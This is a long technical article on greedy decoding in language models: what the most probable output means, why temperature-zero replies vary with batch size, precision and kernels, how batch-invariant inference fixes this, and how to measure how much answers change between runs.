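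The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a correct output. As Eikema and Aziz point out, choosing the most probable string amounts to assuming that only an exact match with the correct text has any value. That assumption suits a task with one correct label, but not the birthplace question, where "Illinois, in Springfield" is as good an answer as "Springfield, Illinois".

Huang and Yuan also argue for greedy decoding. They treat the logits as scores that rank possible next tokens by preference, not as a step towards probabilities, so the natural rule for them is to take the top-ranked token. The greedy output would then be the model's preferred reply even though it is not the most probable one. Their evidence comes from translation and summarisation. It helps explain why greedy text is good in those tasks, but it doesn't establish that the greedy answer to a factual question is the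 one the model best supports.

### Repetition in high-probability text

In longer, open-ended text, greedy decoding often fails to stop, which is the opposite of the problem with exact search. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 28.94% for beam search and 0.28% for human text. Each repetition made the next one more probable.

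The tokens in the greedy text had an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.67, compared with 0.08 for the human text. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a better model would not remove it. With 64 or more partial texts in the beam, GPT-2 Large tended to stop immediately after the prompt, much as the translation models did.

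### Do these findings hold for current models?

Most of this evidence comes from translation models and from GPT-2, which nobody had trained to answer questions. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable replies to 1,000 instructions from Meta's LLaMA-7B and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with LLaMA, but only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable reply was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

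Whether the mode was empty also depended on the kind of question. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly for prompts that asked for a single fact, while Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes mainly for open-ended requests. The most probable string is therefore a more useful notion when a prompt asks for a fact, such as a birthplace, than when it asks for an essay.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) ran a small test on a more recent model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, comparing its greedy answers to a constrained puzzle with a reference answer. The greedy answer was correct and far more probable than the reference. The paper rightly advises reading this result narrowly, because a comparison with one alternative cannot show that no other string is more probable. Published exact searches appear to stop at models of about LLaMA-7B's size,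 so it is unknown how often the largest current models give an empty output the highest probability.

### Competition between wordings

The birthplace example also depends on one answer's probability being split between two wordings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in multiple-choice tests, where evaluators often take the most probable listed option as the model's choice. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is equally correct but not on the list, so "Puddle" can score higher than "Whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but "Canada" scored higher once the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S.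 of A."

Their remedy divides an option's probability given the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". An option then no longer scores low just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on an easier science test from 73.5% to 63.3%. The top choice also becomes the option whose probability the question raises by the largest factor, which may not be the most probable option.

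Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between wordings of the same answer can change a model's choice. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "Puddle", "Whirlpool bath" would still be ahead. With the options and two worked examples in the prompt, such competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions by instruction-tuned models. But listing the options did not always help, and some models trained only to predict text became less accurate.

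Free-form questions have no list of options, so competition between wordings of the same answer is harder to rule out. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on short factual questions. In one case, where the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the first tokens of its accepted names had a total probability of 0.50, mostly split among "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13) and "St" (0.12). Greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which had a probability of 0.31.

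Yeom and colleagues report that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model, the possible first tokens of the correct answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. The share rose with model size. This doesn't mean that the models "knew" the answer in all those cases, because a first token's probability covers every answer that begins with it. In about four fifths of the cases, greedy decoding chose a suitable first token and then went wrong, as when the answer was Adam Smith and the model wrote "Adam Levine". Likewise, in the birthplace example, "Springfield" and "Illinois" have a total probability of 0.65 as first words, but Springfield, Illinois has only 0.43.

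In 3% to 10% of the errors, the greedy first token did not fit the correct answer at all. Even in these clearer cases, split wording was often not the cause. In the larger instruction-tuned models, one wording had nearly all of the correct answer's probability, and the wrong token was still more probable. The wrong token had 1.45 times the combined probability of the correct first tokens in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 1.65 times in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings would not reverse a typical case, though it could reverse some. Competition between wordings is therefore a real defect of greedy decoding, but probably a minor source of error in large tuned models. Yeom and colleagues could not check closed commercial models, which do not provide the necessary probabilities.

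### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

Once greedy decoding has chosen "Springfield", it cannot go back to "Boston". This matters more when the first token gives the answer and the rest of the reply justifies it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, using greedy decoding. Of these, 500 asked whether a number was prime, 500 asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and 500 asked whether a list of flights connected two cities.

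The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98.4% of ChatGPT's replies and 95.7% of GPT-4's. Zhang and colleagues argue that these problems take several steps of computation, more than the network can do before producing a single token. Average accuracy was 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4. Every question within a set had the same correct answer, so a general tendency to favour "Yes" or to favour "No" could account for part of these scores.

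GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Both the claims and the rejections came from greedy decoding, so a model's answers at temperature zero contradicted each other even without random variation. Error rates were similarly high with sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9.

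The models made fewer errors when asked to reason first. With the instruction "Let's think step by step", they got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. Most of the remaining wrong answers contained errors that followed from an early mistake in the reasoning. So "No, it is not prime" was the most probable opening to a direct question, but the models could reach a different answer about the same number when they reasoned first.

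The explanation a model gives after a verdict is also poor evidence of how it reached that verdict. The factors 13 and 745 came after "No" and may have played no part in producing it. Similarly, the object a model names at the end of twenty questions is poor evidence that it chose that object earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls the mistake of relying on either kind of evidence "deferred commitment".

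In current reasoning models, the reasoning normally comes first, as in the better of these two conditions. An answer a can then follow many different reasoning texts r, and its total probability is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Greedy decoding follows only one reasoning text r. If most of the other reasoning texts lead to a different answer, the greedy answer is not the most probable one, just as "Springfield, Ohio" was not. Yeom and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that about 20% of the tokens in written reasoning, or about 200 in every 1,000, are "forking tokens", where the next token is uncertain and determines the direction of the argument. There is little direct evidence on how often greedy reasoning ends in a minority answer, but an evaluator can check by sampling the reasoning many times. Turning the reasoning off to get a one-word verdict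 recreates the conditions under which GPT-4 did badly.

### What "the model's top choice" can mean

When a greedy output is called the model's most probable answer, the phrase can only mean that each token was the most probable one after the tokens before it. An evaluator can sometimes claim more by calculating the probability of the whole reply. If it is above 0.5 at T=1, all other replies together have a probability below 0.5, so the greedy reply is the most probable string and expresses the most probable meaning. This also holds at any lower temperature, because lowering the temperature raises the probability of the top token at every step.

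The test requires the token probabilities, and few replies longer than a phrase will pass it. "Springfield, Ohio", with a probability of 0.22, fails. When a reply fails, a more probable answer may exist, so the evaluator has to sample replies and group them by meaning before calling any answer the most probable.

A greedy test can miss training text that a model can reproduce, as well as rare harmful replies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that earlier tests often used greedy decoding because researchers thought it took less computation, although other decoding methods recover more of the text. A less probable token at one step can lead to a passage that is highly probable overall.

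When a yes-or-no question has a one-token answer, the greedy output is usually also the most probable string and the most probable meaning, apart from variants such as "Yes" and "yes". "The model's top choice" is then unambiguous for that prompt. The same model can still give the opposite answer after a few lines of reasoning, as GPT-4 did on questions about prime numbers.

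## Why temperature zero gives different outputs, and how to prevent it

Greedy decoding makes no random draw, so when a server returns two different texts for the same prompt at temperature zero, the logits must have differed. The weights and formulas are the same in both runs. The usual cause is that the server added the same numbers in a different order because it was handling a different number of other requests at the time.

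### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the resulting rounding with a format that holds three significant digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer stores it as 1,250.

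Since every addition can round, (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab summed eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different results.

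Language models usually run at much lower precision than this, often in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. The exact total is 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, the result rounds to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

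Each logit depends on a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms. Adding the terms of any of these sums in a different order can change the last digits of the logit.

### The story about racing threads

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. A kernel is a routine that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on these cores. A popular explanation for the different outputs is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its part to the total as it finishes, so the order of addition changes from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to thread scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab quotes them and argues that this explanation misses the real cause.

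Cores can race like this in an operation called an atomic add, where the hardware guarantees that every core's contribution will be included but not in which order. But the forward pass, the computation that turns a text into next-token logits, typically contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole one by itself. When several cores have to share a sum, the kernel can store their partial results and combine them in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

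Thinking Machines Lab supports this with a test in which it multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Every result was identical to the last bit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) checked whole models by running each text alone, twice, and the top token never changed between the two runs. If racing threads were the main cause, both tests should have shown some variation.

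A common precaution is to set a machine-learning library such as PyTorch to use only deterministic algorithms, but Yuan and colleagues note that outputs can still vary. One reason is that the setting makes a kernel repeat its result when the input is the same, but doesn't stop the server from putting a request into a batch of a different size.

### How other people's requests change the sums

Servers process requests in batches to make better use of the hardware. Mathematically, the other requests in a batch should not affect the result for any one of them, but in practice, kernels divide up the work differently depending on the batch size.

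With a large batch, there are enough separate sums for each core to compute one from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial totals. For four numbers, the first method computes ((a + b) + c) + d and the second computes (a + b) + (c + d). Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as a million.

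A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives the same result for a request at any batch size, and most kernels are not. Someone who sent a server exactly the same set of requests twice would get the same outputs, but an individual user controls only one request, and the number of others depends on how busy the server is. Those other requests affect the user's output only through their number, not their content. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load is the main reason nearly all language-model services are nondeterministic, and that it also affects services running on CPUs and Google's TPU chips. It tested this on its own server, so its conclusion about closed commercial services is a well-founded inference rather than a measurement.

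Changing the batch size doesn't always change the sums. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared texts run alone with the same texts run in batches. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, which suggests that the library added the numbers in the same order for all three. They describe the effect as a small set of possible arithmetic paths, not as random noise. In one model, texts of 512 tokens gave the same results alone as in batches of 8, 16 or 32, but with texts of 384 tokens, only the batch of 32 matched the results from running them alone. An evaluator who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the setup was deterministic.

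In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) also saw a greedy reply change with batch size. The reply, from Qwen3-8B, changed at its 58th token in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128, and the change did not recur when Verma repeated the experiment. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also ran the same operations on an Apple computer, which has its own GPU software, and found no differences between batch sizes. The order of addition affects floating-point results, but a kernel's developers decide whether that order depends on the batch.

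### From a last-digit difference to a different text

A small change in the logits changes the output of greedy decoding only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured this on a small Qwen model in FP16, another 16-bit format. Over 32,640 next-token predictions, moving from a single text to a batch of 32 changed the margin between the top two logits by at most 0.086. The top token changed in 62 cases, all with a margin below 0.05, which means the leading token was at most 5% more likely than the runner-up.

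Yuan and colleagues show one such reversal in BF16. In one run, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it was 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would account for the change.

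After a reversal, the two runs have different contexts, so everything that follows can differ even without further rounding differences. Longer replies contain more near-ties where a reversal can happen. Yuan and colleagues found that near-ties are common in reasoning models, whose replies can run to thousands of tokens, and that the resulting differences were large enough to change some benchmark scores.

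Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. Then 992 texts gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true because Queens is part of New York City, so this first split changed the wording and level of detail more than the claim. The 992 texts must have split again later, because no text occurred more than 78 times. Thinking Machines Lab's figure of 80 is a count of different texts, not different claims, so we can't tell from it how many different accounts of Feynman's life the model gave.

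The 992 to 8 split reflects how often the server's arithmetic happened to put "Queens" first, not the model's confidence in it. If rounding alone reversed the order, the two tokens had almost the same probability, and sampling at T=1 would have picked them about equally often. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero is therefore a poor way to estimate how strongly a model prefers an answer.

Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Verma points out that a small numerical change near a routing boundary could send the token to different experts. That could change the logits by more than rounding alone would, so the two tokens may have been less close than in an ordinary model. Verma calls this a plausible extra source of variation but did not record which experts the models used.

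When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is the best evidence that batch size was responsible, since the model, prompt and temperature had not changed.

### Hardware, precision and software

Even with a fixed batch size, a model may produce different text on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on two types of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the L40S, using two or four GPUs at a time. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a result and they then combine the parts, which also affects the order in which numbers are added. Token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They also tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, though this pattern was less consistent on the A100.

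Numerical precision determines how large the differences are. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same model on the same GPU in three numerical formats and compared texts processed alone with texts processed in a batch of 32.

| Format | Bits after the leading digit | Gap between 1 and the next number | Top token changed (of 32,640) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 45 |
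| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0 |

The smallest observed change in the margin was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios are exactly what we would expect from the differences in mantissa bits between the formats (2^3 and 2^13).

The choice of software can also change the output. Attention, the part of the network that combines information from earlier tokens, can be computed with several different sets of kernels. Verma switched between two of them, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, within the same program and with greedy decoding. The text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. Verma reran only one model with the same kernels, and fewer than 1% of its texts changed. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses stored results when several prompts begin the same way, also changed many of the texts. Someone who publishes a greedy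 answer with only the model's name and "temperature 0" therefore omits details that others would need to reproduce it.

### When the most probable token disappears

Unlike rounding, which swaps tokens that are nearly tied, a software fault can remove a token that is well ahead. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 attributes the dropped tokens that the company found in Claude's output in December 2024 to mismatched precision. The models computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler (which translates the code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to FP32 to make them faster. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero.

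In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. It also removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer necessary, but the workaround had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and drop the top token.

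This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed it affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company withdrew the code in September, switched to an exact method, and moved some additional operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

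A separate error in the same weeks gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked questions in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic states that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. The bug is compatible with that policy, but it appeared only at some batch sizes, and load affects batch size, so a busy server could have given worse answers by accident. An evaluator who collected a false answer from Haiku 3.5 under greedy decoding during those days could not be sure that it consisted of the model's top-ranked tokens.

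### Kernels that ignore the batch

The most direct way to prevent the variation is to make every kernel sum each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the three operations in the forward pass that involve sums. Operations that treat each number separately need no change.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. An ordinary kernel gives each token's list to one core but splits the sum among several when the batch is small. The batch-invariant version never splits the sum, which leaves some cores idle when there are few requests, but small batches run quickly anyway.

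Matrix multiplication is harder, because fast libraries switch to a different method, and even to different hardware instructions, for small batches. The simplest solution is to use one configuration for every size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, this was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library, and the slowdown was largest at very small batch sizes.

Attention is the hardest of the three. The server caches the results for earlier tokens, and it may process a long prompt all at once or in several pieces. For example, a kernel might work in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, with one block in each group partly full. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. This changes how the sum is grouped, which can change the rounding. Thinking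 Machines Lab avoids this by putting the new tokens into the cache before the attention kernel runs.

Generating a reply poses a further problem. The model processes one new token at a time, but attention has to sum over all the preceding text, and when that text is long, the kernel must split the sum among cores to be fast enough. An ordinary kernel uses as many equal pieces as it takes to keep all the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250, or a different number of pieces on a busier server. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of the load.

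To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one GPU. Each reply was about 100 tokens long. The lab served the model with vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models.

| Configuration | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| vLLM, default settings | 26 |
| First deterministic version | 55 |
| With an improved attention kernel | 42 |

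The improved version took about 62% longer than the default. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise this early demonstration, so the slowdown need not be permanent. The developers of SGLang, a rival program, built on the same kernels that month, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%.

Besides reproducible evaluation, reinforcement learning is another reason to accept such a slowdown. In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies and then learns from their scores, often with different software for the two steps. Small numerical differences between the two programs make the model being trained slightly different from the one that wrote the replies. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this difference. It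 ran smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, although a standard statistical correction also worked.

### More precise arithmetic and selective checks

Running the model in FP32 makes the order of the sums matter less, so an evaluator can do this instead of fixing the order. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but they estimate that it needs twice as much memory and time as BF16.

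The paper's own method, LayerCast, used 34% less memory than full FP32. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the multiplication that uses them. All the calculations therefore take place in FP32, but only a small part of the model is held in FP32 at any moment. Since the arithmetic is still 32-bit, LayerCast probably saves little of the extra time that FP32 takes.

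Neither FP32 nor LayerCast guarantees identical texts. With LayerCast, up to 3.4% of outputs still diverged when Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size or the number of GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels can give identical output every time, but only if the type of hardware and the software version stay the same. Higher precision makes a reversal from any of these causes less likely, so it may be the better choice for laboratories that want to compare results from different GPUs.

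Another approach is to use the fast kernels and check only the doubtful tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe MarginGate, a system that repeats a step with slower, deterministic arithmetic whenever the margin is below a set threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made whole replies repeatable by checking 18.56% of the steps.

### Training a model to have wider margins

All of these methods slow the model down every time someone uses it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead, so that near-ties would be less common. They fine-tuned small models with the loss function

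$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\bigr)$$

where L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong next token, ℓ⁽¹⁾ and ℓ⁽²⁾ are the two highest logits, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The new term is zero if the margin is at least m, and it grows as the margin gets smaller.

To choose m, they measured batch-induced changes in the margin and found the 99.9th percentile, Q. They set m to 2Q so that the top token would stay ahead even if its logit fell by Q and the runner-up's rose by Q. Of the five values of m tested, 2Q widened the margins most per unit of predictive accuracy lost.

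The main test used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a set of school maths problems. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, the new loss function reduced the number of reversed tokens from 197 to 128 (35%). The share of replies that differed between a single run and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 35.94% to 33.06%. With the loss function's margin cut to a quarter, accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points, but fewer reversals disappeared.

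Even after this training, more than a third of the replies still depended on the batch. The training made near-ties rarer but did not eliminate them, and it did not change the size of the rounding errors. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems, and some of the model families that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried did not benefit. They only trained models with up to about half a billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would work on the larger models people use as chatbots.

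Even if it did, it would be an odd way to find out a model's answer. The new term works by widening the lead of whichever token is on top, whether or not that token is correct. An earlier version that favoured the correct token made near-ties more common, because it raised lower-ranked tokens until they were level with the leader. Using the new term also changes the weights, so an evaluator who used it to get a stable answer would be testing a different model.

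### Current support and its gaps

People who run open-weight models themselves can now turn on deterministic arithmetic with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page lists support for most recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs and for AMD Instinct and Intel chips. According to an earlier version of the page, the feature required an Nvidia GPU of the H100 generation or later. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option. In this mode, SGLang cannot reuse the cached beginning of a prompt with the FlashInfer attention kernels, but it can with two other common sets of kernels.

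The setting doesn't always work as intended. In a seminar report, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested several small models with the first batch-invariant code for vLLM and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed success. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the blogger monishver11 describes a later failure. One of vLLM's own tests compares normal decoding with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them together. In batch-invariant mode at temperature zero, the two outputs should match, and on most hardware they did, but on Nvidia's L4 GPU they sometimes differed. Sending a prompt both alone and among many others, and comparing the texts, is therefore a useful check before describing a setup as deterministic.

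Customers of a closed service cannot choose its kernels, so they cannot make the provider add numbers in a fixed order. They can record the date and settings and repeat the request.

SGLang's deterministic mode also lets users set a seed for each request, so they can repeat sampled replies as well as greedy ones.

### Another order would have been just as good

With batch-invariant kernels, the Feynman prompt gives the same text every time. But that text depends on implementation choices unrelated to the prompt, such as splitting the attention sum into pieces of 256 tokens instead of 128. A developer who chose 128 would also get 1,000 identical texts, but they might differ from the text produced with 256. Neither order of summation is the correct one. In the BF16 example, 1 and 1.0078 are both proper results of adding the same three numbers.

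With exact arithmetic, the order of addition would make no difference, and each prompt would have only one greedy output unless two tokens tied exactly. FP32 comes closer to exact arithmetic than BF16 does, so its output is a better guide to what the weights imply, but a provider that runs the model in BF16 may deliver something else. And if the exact calculation put "Queens" ahead of "New York City" by a thousandth of a logit, that would be a fact about the weights but a poor reason to call one of them the model's answer and the other an error.

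The probabilities are much less sensitive to rounding than greedy output is. When "have" overtook "know" in the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of "know" fell only from 49.75% to 46.64%. Users sampling at T=1 would have seen "know" about three fewer times in every hundred replies. With greedy decoding, the same shift replaced "know" with "have" every time.

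## Measuring how far temperature-zero answers vary

An evaluator can measure how much a model's temperature-zero output varies by repeating prompts and comparing the replies. The result depends on whether the evaluator compares wording, answers or overall scores. Replies with different wording can give the same answer, and a model can get the same score on two test runs while getting different questions right.

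### A procedure and four measures

The evaluator should first fix everything the service allows: the model version, the system prompt, the exact prompt wording, temperature zero, top-p, the seed and the maximum length. The evaluator should then send each prompt many times. On a closed service, spreading the requests over several days helps because the load on the servers changes. People who run the model themselves can vary the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, one at a time. With an open-weight model, they can also compare providers, but providers may use different software or store the weights at lower precision, so a difference may have causes other than rounding.

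The evaluator can then score four things separately.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Share of prompts for which all replies match exactly | Whether the differences matter |
| First differing token | Position at which two replies separate | Whether they end in the same answer |
| Same extracted answer | Share of prompts for which all replies give the same final answer | Differences in the explanation |
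| Benchmark accuracy | Share of correct answers in each run | Which questions changed |

If every reply to a prompt is identical, the extracted answers are identical too, and if all the answers are the same, so is the accuracy. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose a test has two questions, and a model gets only question 1 right on Monday and only question 2 right on Tuesday. Its accuracy is 50% on both days, but both answers have changed. An early difference in wording may also leave the extracted answer unchanged, since, as Yuan and colleagues point out, a reversal might only replace "the" with "that".

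The number of repetitions affects the result as well. If a model gives its less common answer with probability q on each request, the chance of seeing it at least once in N requests is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

For q = 5%, this is 40% with 10 requests, 64% with 20 and 99% with 100. More requests therefore reveal more unstable prompts, so an evaluator shouldn't directly compare a share found with 10 requests to one found with 20.

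### Different texts with the same answer

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Task | Identical text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
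|---|---|---|---|
| Putting three objects in order | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Spotting a humorous edit of a name | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

GPT-4o never produced the same text ten times on either the humorous edits or college mathematics, so comparing texts would make the two tasks look equally unstable. But it nearly always chose the same option on the humorous edits, while half of its answers changed on college mathematics.

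On the 100-question mathematics task, GPT-4o got 44 questions right in all ten runs, 12 wrong in all ten, and the other 44 right in only some runs. Picking the best of the ten replies to each question would give an accuracy of 88%, and picking the worst would give 44%. For Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, the same calculation gives 75% and 3%. No single run had these scores. Across the models and tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between actual runs.

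Longer outputs tended to agree less across runs, both in their text and in their answers. Atil and colleagues suggest that commercial users could limit output length to reduce instability. This could backfire on problems that need several steps, because the limit may force the model to answer before it has worked through them.

Extracting the answer introduces errors. Atil and colleagues relied on a parser with many hard-coded rules, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls this step trivial for multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. For GPT-3.5 on the humorous edits, without worked examples, Atil and colleagues report the same text on 97.2% of questions but the same answer on only 95.6%. That is impossible if the parser always extracts the same answer from the same text, so small differences between their figures may not mean much.

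Instability also builds up when one output feeds into the next. Atil and colleagues calculate that a dialogue system with four classifiers in a row, each 95% stable, would be 81% stable overall if the classifiers vary independently. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models remained highly unreliable at temperature zero, and attributed this to small differences that compound over tokens and turns. Single-question tests may therefore underestimate how much long conversations vary.

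### Verdicts on legal questions

A change of answer matters more when the answer is a verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from US appeals court cases in which a judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and giving the facts and the best arguments for each side. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per question at temperature zero. They had the models reason step by step, then asked for a clear final answer in a second request.

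| Model | Questions on which both parties won at least once | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

Claude and GPT-4o agreed with the courts about equally often, but GPT-4o gave both verdicts across repeated runs on four times as many questions as Claude.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better than chance and Gemini did worse, with margins of error of about one percentage point. These margins treat the 10,000 calls to each model as independent. But most of the 20 calls about a question gave the same answer, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of questions, and a more realistic margin is about four points. With that margin, none of the three clearly differs from chance. Repeating questions helps measure how stable a model's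 answers are, but a more precise estimate of its accuracy requires more questions.

A legal expert compared pairs of replies in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary. The models answered yes when they ruled for one side and no when they ruled for the other. Someone who reads only one of these replies sees a competent argument for a firm conclusion and can't tell that the next request might produce the opposite one.

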